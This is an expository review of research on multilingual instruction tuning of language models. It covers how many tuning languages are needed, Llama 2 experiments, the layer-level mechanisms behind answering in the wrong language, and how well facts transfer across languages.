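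Like Shaham and colleagues, who used 4,640 examples, Soykan and Şahin kept the total fixed, at 67,000. Their BLOOM model did best with 13 or 14 languages and worse with more. But the differences were tiny. Average accuracy was 56.1% before tuning, 56.7% with the best kind of 14-language set and 56.5% with all 52 languages. Multiple-choice tests like these may be insensitive to what instruction tuning changes.

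The number of languages can matter much more when the behavior is harder to carry over. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in English whatever the user's language. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tuned a 3.35-billion-parameter model on English reasoning together with translated reasoning in one, two or ten other languages. On school arithmetic in languages for which it had no translated reasoning, the share of its reasoning in the user's language rose from 14% with one added language to 35% with two and 60% with ten, while accuracy stayed about the same. On a test of following detailed instructions, the share rose only from 10% to 16%. Here too, more languages meant more data, but going from two to ten was evidently worthwhile.

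In a separate experiment, Mofakhami and colleagues replaced English reasoning data making up a tenth of the training mixture with ordinary multilingual instructions and responses. In the languages without translated reasoning, the share of arithmetic reasoning in the user's language rose from 46% to 89%, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. The ordinary examples covered the test languages, so this resembles PaLM 2's 40 non-English examples more than it resembles transfer to a language missing from the training mixture. Later work on Aya models of 7 and 35 billion parameters addresses how much is gained by using far more non-English data.

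### Similarity between languages

Shaham and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on how similar the languages are. If it did, a developer could choose tuning languages by family or script. The test used Slavic languages, including Russian and Serbian, which use the Cyrillic alphabet, and Croatian and Slovenian, which use the Latin one. Serbian and Croatian speakers can largely understand each other.

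None of this predicted the scores. Tuning on Croatian helped Russian more than tuning on Serbian did, even though Croatian and Russian use different alphabets, and Serbian and Croatian did not help each other more than the other languages helped them. Russian was the best source overall. But all of these languages are related, so the test compares similar languages with slightly more similar ones. It provides little evidence about whether Czech examples help Russian more than they help Chinese.

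*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) also found no effect of language relatedness, using a wider contrast. The study tuned seven models on 4,800 reading questions in Arabic dialects, then tested them on three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The model that gained most, GPT-OSS-120B, improved by 44 points in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, but also by 33 in French. After adjustment for the models' scores before tuning, the related languages gained about eight points less than the others. The figures for individual languages are rough because each had only 100 questions. The training responses were also single digits, so the models could learn little more than the format of the test.

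Other results suggest the opposite. In *Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (2025), tuning on Chinese helped Japanese and Korean more than European languages, while tuning on French helped European languages more. Chinese is not in the same family as Japanese or Korean, but both have borrowed many words from it, so shared vocabulary may explain the result. For each test language, Ji and Chen added up how closely it was related to every language in the tuning mixture. On story endings in Swahili, this sum had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.56 for the number of languages. However, the sum jumps when Swahili is added to the mixture, so much of the correlation may come from having Swahili examples rather than examples in related languages.

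How much similarity between languages affects transfer probably depends on what the model has to learn. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) studied 263 languages on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and found that the effect of similarity varied with the task and with how similarity was defined. Similarity clearly matters in pretraining, where a model learns the languages themselves. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much pretraining on one language helps or hinders another for 1,444 pairs, and found that a shared script and a shared family were each associated with better transfer. English was still among the five best sources for 19 of the 30 languages in its main comparison. Similarity would plausibly matter less in tuning if tuning mostly teaches a model what to do with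 a request, not how to read it.

### Share of the pretraining text

Shaham and colleagues also asked whether languages with more pretraining text make better tuning languages. Excluding English, the correlation between a language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining documents and the average score of the model tuned on it was only 0.22.

This is weak evidence that pretraining share does not matter. With eleven languages, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.22 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7, so the relationship could still be strong. The correlation also excludes English, the best source language.

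The choice of languages makes a low correlation more likely too. All twelve came from a list of the 50 most common languages in PaLM 2's pretraining text, so even the rarest of them probably had plenty. A correlation shrinks when the sample covers only part of the range. Suppose that it is 0.6 across all languages and that the chosen ones have a third of the full spread in pretraining share. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the expected correlation in the sample is

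(0.6 × ⅓) / √(1 − 0.6² + (0.6 × ⅓)²) ≈ 0.24

which is about what they found. The result therefore cannot be extended to languages that are nearly absent from pretraining, like Burmese in BLOOM.

The PaLM 2 correlation is also consistent with the BLOOM finding that models do better in languages with more pretraining text, because the BLOOM finding is about the language of the test rather than the language of the tuning data. The side-by-side score also hides most of the effect of the test language, since a model with weak Swahili is compared with another that has the same weakness. Soykan and Şahin measured both relationships. After tuning, BLOOM's accuracy in a language tended to rise with that language's share of the pretraining text, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.65. But in four of the five models they tested, the combined pretraining share of the tuning languages did not significantly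 predict how well the tuned model did.

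## Llama 2 tuned in one to six languages

PaLM 2's pretraining data included plenty of text in every language tested, but Llama 2's included much less. German, the most common language after English in Llama 2's data, accounted for only about 3.4 billion of 2 trillion tokens. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich investigated how many languages such a model must be tuned in before it responds well in other languages.

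### Replacing 200 conversations at a time

Kew and colleagues started with 3,200 English conversations from OpenAssistant, the volunteer-written collection that Shaham and colleagues also used. They replaced 200 of them with Spanish conversations and another 200 with Russian ones, then did the same for German, Chinese and French. With all six languages included, 31.25% of the conversations were non-English. They tuned a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each mixture using LoRA, with added weights amounting to about 2.3% of the model's size.

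The tests covered up to 19 languages, depending on the task. Apart from English, seven were high-resource (2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens each in Llama 2's pretraining text) and eight were medium-resource (0.2 to 1.8 billion each). The low-resource languages were Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which are too rare in that text to appear in Meta's published list.

| Task | What the model does | Score | Effect of adding tuning languages |
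|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Responds to 300 translated requests | Helpfulness from 1 to 6, from an LLM judge | Large gain |
| Simplification | Rewrites a sentence in plainer words | Comparison with a reference, multiplied by response-language agreement | Large gain |
| Reading | Copies a short answer out of a passage | Match with the correct answer | Small gain in some languages |
| Common sense | Picks one of five lettered answers | Accuracy | No consistent gain |
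| XNLI | Judges whether one sentence implies another | Accuracy, from likelihoods | None |

### A score of 1 for the wrong language

Because the chat judge, GPT-3.5, could not be trusted to penalize the wrong language, Kew and colleagues set the score to 1, the lowest possible, whenever a language classifier found that the response did not match the request. Let a be the share of responses in the right language and q their average score. The overall average is then

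a × q + (1 − a) × 1

Suppose an English-tuned model answers half of its Finnish requests in Finnish, with an average score of 4, and the other half in English, with an average score of 1. Its overall average is 2.5. If adding some Spanish examples to the tuning data makes the model always answer in Finnish, the average rises to 4, even though the Finnish responses are no better than before. The simplification score similarly falls by half if half the outputs are in English.

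The penalty makes sense for a user who reads no English, but it is harsh if the user could have used a good English answer. It also means that a large jump in helpfulness may reflect only a change in the language of the answers.

The other tasks suggest that this is most of what happened. In the common-sense test the model only has to name a letter, and in XNLI a program compares likelihoods, so the model has little or no chance to respond in the wrong language. Adding tuning languages made no consistent difference to either. XNLI is weaker evidence because its scores were about the same in every training setting, so tuning on chats may not have taught the model anything useful for this task that could transfer. BLOOM's XNLI scores did rise after tuning, but BLOOM was tuned on templated tasks, which are much more like the test than chats are.

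Chen and colleagues provided more direct evidence in an earlier 2023 experiment, which compared judge scores before and after a similar penalty. Scores fell far more for models tuned only on English than for the others, which means many of the English-only models' responses were reasonable answers in the wrong language.

### Two languages or three

Replacing the first 200 English conversations with Spanish ones sharply raised chat helpfulness in the high- and medium-resource languages. Adding Russian raised it a little more, and then it leveled off. The models did about as well in languages missing from the tuning data as in those it included. English scores did not fall, even with almost a third of the English conversations replaced.

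Kew and colleagues repeated the chat test with other base models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, two tuning languages were usually enough, and its scores in high- and medium-resource languages often matched its English scores. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as the much larger Llama 2 and also leveled off at two tuning languages. It was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Falcon 7B, whose pretraining text was even more heavily English, improved in a few major European languages and Chinese but often got the lowest score in the others.

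*Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* concludes that two to three languages are "necessary and sufficient" for transfer in English-centric models. "Sufficient" here means that further languages add little, not that the model becomes as good in Finnish as in English, and the paper's first version notes a clear gap on every task. "Necessary" is too strong, because Falcon did well in French after English-only tuning, and Chirkova and Nikoulina later argued that English alone can be enough for Llama 2 too.

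Another limitation is that the main experiment always added Spanish first, so its two-language results cover only English and Spanish. Shaham and colleagues had tried several orders and pairs on PaLM 2, so their evidence for the value of a second language is more general.

In the main mixtures, the number of non-English conversations also rises with the number of languages. To separate the two effects, Kew and colleagues fixed the number of non-English conversations at 400 and divided them among more and more languages. Helpfulness rose with each added language. When they kept the languages fixed and added more non-English conversations, scores were generally lower and improved less. For a developer with 400 non-English examples, spreading them over several languages seems better than using only one.

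### The check with translated examples

The model might also have improved simply because its instructions were more varied, which is known to help tuning. The Spanish conversations were not translations of the English ones they replaced, so they added new requests as well as a new language.

To test whether the gain required more varied instructions or could come from added languages alone, Kew and colleagues rebuilt the mixtures, using GPT-3.5 to translate English conversations from the original set into Spanish, Russian and the other languages. The mixtures now had the same instructions and differed only in language. The results were not significantly different from those with conversations originally written in each language, so adding languages can produce the gain without more varied instructions.

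More varied instructions might still help. All OpenAssistant volunteers followed the same guidelines, so a Spanish volunteer may have written much the same kind of request as an English one.

### The Alpaca comparison

Chen and colleagues used much more tuning data and mostly older base models. They took Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses written by a stronger language model, and machine-translated it into eight languages. They compared several ways to use the same amount of computation, including tuning on the 52,000 English examples and tuning on a random sample of 52,000 from all nine languages, or about 5,800 in each.

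The test set was 50 requests translated by native speakers. GPT-3.5 scored each response from 1 to 3, and a response in the wrong language got 0, so a perfect total was 150. English-only tuning of BLOOM and Pythia gave reasonable scores in Spanish and French but very low ones in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Tuning on the mixed sample was much more reliable across languages for the same training compute. The main exception was BLOOM in Chinese, where the English-tuned model was not far behind the mixed-sample model after full fine-tuning.

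The tuning method mattered even more in Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the tuning data. With LoRA, English-tuned BLOOM models scored far below the multilingual ones, but with full fine-tuning they came close or did better. Kew and colleagues used only LoRA, so Llama 2's apparent need for a second language might be partly due to LoRA. The evidence is thin, because there were only 50 requests per language and all the Norwegian scores were low.

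Chen and colleagues also tuned models on the full data in all nine languages, using nine times the compute. These models did slightly better than those tuned on the small mixed sample in the tuning languages, but worse in Bengali and Norwegian. Long training on a fixed set of languages can apparently make a model worse at responding in others.

### Nonsense in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic

In the three low-resource languages, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got low helpfulness scores whatever the tuning mixture. The multilingually tuned models' responses passed language identification, so the wrong-language penalty does not explain their low scores. Kew and colleagues read some of these responses and found that they looked convincing at first but were mostly nonsense.

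A language classifier can detect that text looks Icelandic, but not whether it answers the question or even makes sense. A chatbot can therefore have nearly perfect response-language agreement in a language and still be useless in it. The LLM judge did detect the problem here, although for languages in non-Latin scripts it scored the original responses slightly higher than their English translations.

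Changing the base model while keeping the same tuning conversations helped more than changing the tuning mixture. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was much better in these languages, though still poor. Llama 3 8B beat it in Greek and Hindi, probably because its pretraining text contained more of both, but it remained poor in Icelandic.

This is compatible with the PaLM 2 study, where a language's share of the pretraining data did not predict whether it was among the best to tune on. Llama 2 failed when the user's own language was rare in pretraining, whichever mix of other languages it was tuned on.

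### From shared middle layers to words

The model produces nonsense for Icelandic because it never learned much of the language. Why a model that can write decent German would answer a German question in English is harder to explain. Researchers call this language confusion, which *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) defines as answering in a language other than the one the user explicitly or implicitly requested, or switching languages partway through.

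The likely cause is in how a model computes its next word. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through layers that each adjust it (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and assigns higher probabilities to better matches. Researchers can make the same comparison after an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. A more reliable version, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer.

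According to *LangFIR* (2026), Wendler and colleagues found in 2024 that Llama 2's early layers represent general features of the words, its middle layers represent concepts in a form close to English, and its late layers move toward tokens of the output language. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) likewise found that candidate words in different languages separate only in the top layers.

Suppose that a Finnish user asks how to cook an omelette, and the model has reached the point where it needs the word for "egg", which is "muna" in Finnish:

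1. The early layers combine the pieces of Finnish words into a representation of what the user wants.
2. In the middle layers, this representation is similar to the one for the same request in English, and the logit lens may show "egg" as the likeliest next word.
3. In the late layers, "muna" overtakes "egg", and the model writes it.

If the third step fails, the model writes "egg". Its own text now contains English, which makes more English likely.

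This account may also explain why English tuning helps in other languages. If tuning changes how the middle layers process a request, the change should affect any language that the early layers can convert into the shared form. That would fit the transfer seen in BLOOM and PaLM 2.

### Evidence for the order of the layers

A model may not use the information that can be read from its layers, so Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on the layers themselves. They took sentences that a base model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. During the bad translation, they replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the one from the good translation, one layer at a time, and looked at what changed.

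In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, replacing the vector before layer 15 had almost no effect. By layer 16, most outputs switched to English. A vector from a different sentence worked just as well, so the switch did not depend on the content. From layer 17, a vector from the same sentence worked better than one from another sentence, which means the vector now carried content too. This was clearest in a reading test, where accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with a vector from the same question, but stayed near chance with one from another question. Switches to most languages other than English appeared only around layers 22 to 24 and were much less common.

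Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B showed the same order. In Llama, English appeared at layer 13, content at layer 14 and the final language at layer 24, though the changes were more gradual. So English seems to be a default that the late layers must override. But Qian and Scherrer changed only one vector at a time, so information about the final language could be elsewhere in the model in earlier layers.

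The choice of measurement also affects how English the middle layers look. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that Llama 2 7B often gave English words a high probability even when translating between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and Apertus, which are more multilingual. They also compared the logit lens with a method that matches each vector to the language whose typical vectors it resembles. For Llama 3.1, the logit lens still gave English a large share when the other method already favored the language of the task. A middle layer that seems to contain the word "egg" may contain only a concept whose closest match in the vocabulary is English.

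*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the middle layers produce an English draft. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the English words in those layers already follow the target language's word order. Another multilingual model, mGPT, showed no English in its inner layers.

The middle layers also retain information about which language the user is writing in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, ran 400,000 sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. Even in the eighth of its 16 layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences had representations closest to the average for their own language. "Shared" therefore means that the languages' representations overlap a good deal without becoming identical. To answer a Finnish question in Finnish, a model has to retain some information about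 the question's language.

### Switches to English in the last layers

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) traced individual switches to the wrong language. They gave requests in 14 languages other than English to an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B that had no multilingual tuning. On average, 36% of the lines it wrote were in the user's language, ranging from 15% for Vietnamese to 77% for Spanish. A version tuned on many languages reached 98%.

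They first tested how much depends on the point where the language changes. At that point, they replaced the model's wrong-language token with the one the multilingual version would have produced, then let the original model continue. This raised the average to 71%, so the model could often continue in the right language once that token was corrected.

Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare successful responses with ones that were about to switch languages. In both groups, English tokens were the most common among the top ten candidates through the early and middle layers. The user's language overtook English in the last few layers only in the successful responses.

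They then looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one of 14,336 small units in each layer that can add its own vector v to the running total x. Its importance for a token w is the amount by which it raises the token's log probability:

log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

If a neuron raises the probability of an English word from 0.2 to 0.3, its importance is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The most important neurons at the switching points were concentrated in the final layers.

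Some of these neurons are also useful, so switching off the most important ones could damage the model. For each language, Nie and colleagues instead chose the 100 neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingual version. Setting their output to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%. The gain was much larger in Chinese (24% to 89%) than in Korean (24% to 40%). Switching off the neurons that most often ranked as important had almost no effect.

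The edit did little harm on other tasks. Average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI and from 98.4% to 98.2% on judging the sentiment of reviews. The edit's 78% is well short of the 98% from multilingual tuning, though Nie and colleagues say that the two match for most languages. The edit also requires the multilingual version for comparison, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a practical fix.

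Nobody has yet looked for these neurons in the models that Kew and colleagues tuned, but they may help explain the tuning results. Perhaps 200 Spanish conversations weaken the late-layer preference for English, and this helps Finnish and Korean too. That would explain why tuning on an unrelated language is useful and why so few examples are enough. The explanation requires the preference for English to work in much the same way in every language, which is uncertain because the languages differed greatly after the edit.

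### Language confusion in newer models

By late 2025, models had gone from switching entirely to English to making rarer slips, often just a few stray characters. In October 2025, Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested leading models on translation in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet (*Language Confusion Gate*). Misplaced Latin letters appeared in 0.67% of GPT-5-Chat's responses, 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 5.07% of those from the largest Qwen3 model they tested. Some responses contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters instead.

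As in Llama 3, the right word was usually within reach. When Qwen3-8B was about to switch, a token in the right language was among its top three candidates 99% of the time, but the wrong-language token was in first place 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found one reason in the final comparison with the vocabulary. If h is the model's final vector and e the stored vector of a token, the token's score is

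‖h‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

where ‖h‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. A token can therefore win by having a longer stored vector, even if it points in a slightly worse direction. Suppose that the right token has a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 1.0, while a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.28 and a length of 1.1. Since ‖h‖ is the same for both, the Chinese token wins by 0.308 to 0.300. In Qwen3-8B, about 11% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from the low-resource group. This cannot explain switches between English and Chinese, which both have many long vectors.

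Their remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small network that predicts which groups of scripts are acceptable for the next token and blocks the others when necessary. On the translation test, it reduced responses with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Banning English entirely would not work, because a good Arabic answer about programming may need the word "Python". *TLPO* (2026), which trains models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to avoid language confusion, addresses the same problem by testing them under two rules, one that ignores English words and one that counts each as an error.

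## Llama 2 tuned only in English, and its factual errors

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 needs at least one tuning language besides English. Chirkova and Nikoulina disagreed in 2024 after examining English-only tuning more closely. When they tuned Llama 2 on enough English examples with a suitable training setup, it usually answered French, Portuguese and Russian requests in the right language and in a sensible form. But it made more factual errors in those languages than in English, and nothing they changed in the model or the tuning data reduced these errors.

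### One main model and six variations

The main model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, fully fine-tuned on Dolly, a crowdsourced set of about 15,000 English instructions and responses. Chirkova and Nikoulina also trained six variations. One replaced Dolly with LIMA's 1,000 pairs, one replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, and one started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The other three brought in more languages. One used machine translations of Dolly into French, Portuguese and Russian. Another started from TowerBase, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further pretrained on a balanced mix of ten languages. The third combined both changes.

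The test requests are spread roughly evenly across 25 kinds of task, such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe. GPT-3.5 scored all the responses, and native or fluent speakers also scored the responses to 30 requests in each language. A response in the wrong language counted only toward the language score, so the factual accuracy figures cover only responses that the user could read.

People gave the main model these scores, where 2 is the best possible:

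| Quality | English | French | Portuguese | Russian | Average outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| Correct language | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.77 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.46 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

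Helpfulness and factual accuracy fell most outside English. Responses were less helpful partly because they contained factual errors and sometimes gave empty advice. For example, when someone asked in Russian how to install a window blind, the model told them to follow the instructions that came with it.

The factual errors are clearest in the rules of sports. The model explained games popular in the United States well in English but often made up the rules in the other languages. Outside English, it also made more mistakes in calculations and had trouble finding rhymes, though it could still list synonyms.

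The order of the three languages probably means little. French had the lowest accuracy even though Llama 2's pretraining text contains slightly more French than Russian or Portuguese. With only 30 requests per language, one strict reader could produce that result. The gap between English and the rest is better supported, because it appears in all seven models and also when GPT-3.5 does the scoring (1.82 for English against 1.61 for the rest, in the main model).

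The ability to follow requests about form carried over much better. Some requests included extra requirements, such as a short answer, a scientific style or a fixed number of options. The main model met them 65% of the time in Russian and 62% in English, but its responses to these requests were less helpful in Russian (1.31 against 1.49). However, the model produced a web page on request only 14% of the time in Russian, compared with 57% in English.

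### More languages, but no better accuracy

Human scores for the three languages give no evidence that a model gets more facts right in a language, such as French, after more training in it.

| Base model and tuning | Helpfulness | Correct language | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B, translated Dolly | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
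| Llama 2 7B, English Dolly | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| TowerBase 7B, English Dolly | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| TowerBase 7B, translated Dolly | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.26 |
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly with LoRA | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 13B, English LIMA | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

Translated examples made the 13-billion-parameter model more likely to use the right language but less accurate. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell, but by less. Errors in the machine translations may partly explain the drops. The translated set also contains the same 15,000 examples as the English one, so it adds no facts.

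People scored TowerBase's accuracy lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (1.31 against 1.42), while GPT-3.5 scored it higher (1.59 against 1.45). With 90 responses per model, differences of about a tenth of a point are too small to interpret. We can conclude at most that training on text in ten languages did not bring accuracy close to the English level.

### Overfitting to English

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse at everything else, including other languages if the tuning is only in English. The model can make the English responses in the tuning data more likely by learning to answer requests, which also helps in Russian, or by learning to prefer English words, which doesn't. When its Russian gets worse, the tuning data has no Russian examples to correct it.

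How well instruction following carries over to other languages depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Chirkova and Nikoulina tried rates of 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001. At the lowest rate, responses in some languages were less relevant because the model had not learned enough. At the highest, fully fine-tuned models used the wrong language more often and misspelled more words. The middle rate worked well for full fine-tuning, but LoRA needed the highest.

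The researchers chose the learning rate using quick automatic checks of language, spelling and relevance in all four languages, so their choice of settings relied on more than English even though all the tuning examples were in English. In English, the LIMA-tuned model scored 1.60 for helpfulness and 1.83 for factual accuracy, close to the other models. In French, Portuguese and Russian, it often used the wrong language or wrote incoherent text. A developer who tests only in English could easily miss these failures.

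The LIMA-tuned model failed in this way at every learning rate. To test whether LIMA's content was responsible, the researchers tuned on a reduced version of Dolly and got similar results. The number of examples therefore matters more than their content. This is a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis, since LIMA's 1,000 examples were the original evidence for it.

The harm from a small tuning set could come from repetition or from a lack of variety. All the models trained for 1,000 steps, so a model tuned on a set one-fifteenth the size went through each example fifteen times as often, if the examples are equally long. Stopping the LIMA run early would have helped to separate the two causes. The base model matters too, since the more multilingual PaLM 2 kept to the right language even after many passes over a small tuning set.

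### When the larger English set does the damage

A recent study of hate speech seems at first to show the opposite. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) combined 36 English datasets into about 650,000 examples. In most, the task is to decide whether a post is hateful or which category it belongs to, and in some it is to rewrite a toxic sentence politely. The researchers used these examples to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by compressing the original weights.

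On 17 English tasks, this training raised the average score from 50.4 to 70.3. In other languages, the model became worse at classifying posts. It also did worse on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that each represent a particular kind of hateful or harmless statement. A second copy, trained on only 1,000 examples per dataset, stayed at roughly its earlier level in classification and generally improved on HateCheck.

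However, both the large and the small set improved the rewriting of toxic sentences in other languages. The original model had often translated the sentences into English without being asked, and some of the gain came from no longer doing so.

The small set still had up to 36,000 examples, more than twice as many as Dolly, so the two studies do not contradict each other. In one, Llama 2 trained repeatedly on 1,000 varied examples, while in the other, Qwen3 trained on an enormous amount of material about a single subject. Both are ways to overtrain a model on English, and neither study gives a safe number of examples for other models or tasks.

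The errors on HateCheck also suggest that overfitting is only part of the explanation. The model trained on the full set was nearly perfect on harmless sentences in every language, but poor at recognizing slurs, and it did worst in Arabic and Hindi. English examples don't teach a model Hindi slurs. Edman and colleagues suggest that the model knows ordinary text better from pretraining, but a model that answers "not hateful" too readily outside English would produce the same pattern.

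### Is non-English tuning data necessary?

Chirkova and Nikoulina's main model is a counterexample to the claim that Llama 2 needs non-English tuning data. Comparing the two studies' English-only models helps explain why their results differ.

| | Kew and colleagues | Chirkova and Nikoulina |
|---|---|---|
| English tuning data | 3,200 conversations | 15,000 or 1,000 pairs |
| Weights trained | LoRA only | All weights, or LoRA |
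| Learning rate | 0.00001 | Best of three |
| Length of training | 2,000 steps of 64 sequences | 1,000 steps of 4,000 tokens |
| Responses in the wrong language | Lowest possible score | Left out of the other scores |
| Languages tested besides English | Up to 18 | 3 |

The number of examples is the most likely explanation. When Chirkova and Nikoulina tested it directly, Llama 2 failed outside English with 1,000 examples and succeeded with 15,000. Kew and colleagues used 3,200 conversations, much closer to the size that failed. But neither team tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 Dolly examples or on 15,000 conversations, so it is unclear how many are enough.

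Chirkova and Nikoulina's comparison is evidence against LoRA as the cause of the language problems, which Chen and colleagues' results in Bengali and Norwegian had made plausible. Human readers gave the LoRA model and the fully tuned model the same score for correct language (1.87), although GPT-3.5 rated the LoRA model somewhat lower (1.72 against 1.84). LoRA did reduce helpfulness. It could still cause language problems when there are fewer examples, but neither study isolated that combination.

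An excessive learning rate is also an unlikely explanation, because Kew and colleagues used one-tenth of the rate that worked best for LoRA in the other study. But they trained for a long time, on 128,000 sequences (2,000 steps of 64), which is about 40 passes over the data if each sequence holds one conversation. Fewer passes might have preserved more of the other languages, but they did not report trying this. The small size of their main model was not the problem either, because in their tests the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 also needed a second language.

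The difference in scoring explains little for the main model. If every point it lost for language came from a response entirely in the wrong language, those responses would make up (2 − 1.87) / 2, or 6.5%, of the total. Counting each as 0 for helpfulness would lower the average only from 1.35 to about 1.26. The same calculation lowers the LIMA-tuned model's average from 0.94 to 0.60, so the choice of scoring matters a great deal for that model.

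On this evidence, Llama 2 can learn to answer in French, Portuguese and Russian from English examples alone. But these languages are among the more common ones in its pretraining text, and neither study shows that 15,000 English examples would be enough for Finnish or Korean. Adding a few hundred non-English examples is still a sensible precaution, especially for a developer who has few English examples or can't check the results in other languages.

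### Why facts transfer less well than format

Nearly every tuning example teaches the same few habits: addressing the request, using a suitable layout and ending when the response is complete. After thousands of repetitions, the model can apply these habits to new requests. Facts, however, have to be learned one by one. An example about omelettes doesn't teach the rules of baseball, so a model asked about baseball has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. Llama 2 learned most of that from English text.

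A wrong answer in Russian can then mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it when asked in Russian. The invented sports rules look like a retrieval failure, since the same model could explain the games in English. Fixing a retrieval failure may not require the additional pretraining data or larger model that a missing fact would.

Researchers measure how often each happens by asking the same question in several languages. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages, turned them into 384 questions, and translated each question into the other eleven. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article only in the German Wikipedia, so a model that gives his name in Korean has probably carried the fact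 over from German. This method is approximate, because a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia may still be elsewhere on the Korean web.

The researchers report two scores, overall success and transfer. Overall success is the share of cases where the model is right both in the source language (German for Meister) and in the language of the question. The transfer score considers only the facts the model gets right in the source language, and is the share of these it also gets right in the language of the question. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives the share of facts the model knows in the source language, shown in the first column.

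| Model | Right in the source language (%) | Transfer score (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 60.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 40.3 | 8.7 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 17.2 | 1.6 |

Small models fail most of these questions even in the source language, so missing knowledge is probably their larger problem. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered nearly two-thirds correctly in the source language, but got about a third of those wrong when asked in another language. Missing facts cannot explain these errors, because the model had already answered the same questions correctly.

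Making a model bigger helps more with the first problem than the second. Across seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, overall success kept rising with size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model, five times that size, scored only about seven points higher.

Facts also transferred more easily between languages with the same script. Indonesian is unrelated to German or French but uses the Latin alphabet, and facts transferred between it and those two languages about as well as between German and French. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred only 23.5% of its knowledge from Portuguese to Japanese, which use different scripts.

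### Hints in the question

A hint might help if the model has learned a fact but fails to retrieve it. Goldman and colleagues tried several hints on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had an overall success rate of 34.5% without them. Telling the model to use its knowledge from other languages made almost no difference (35.3%). Naming the source language raised the rate to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. When given the relevant passage in the source language, the model got 94.3% right.

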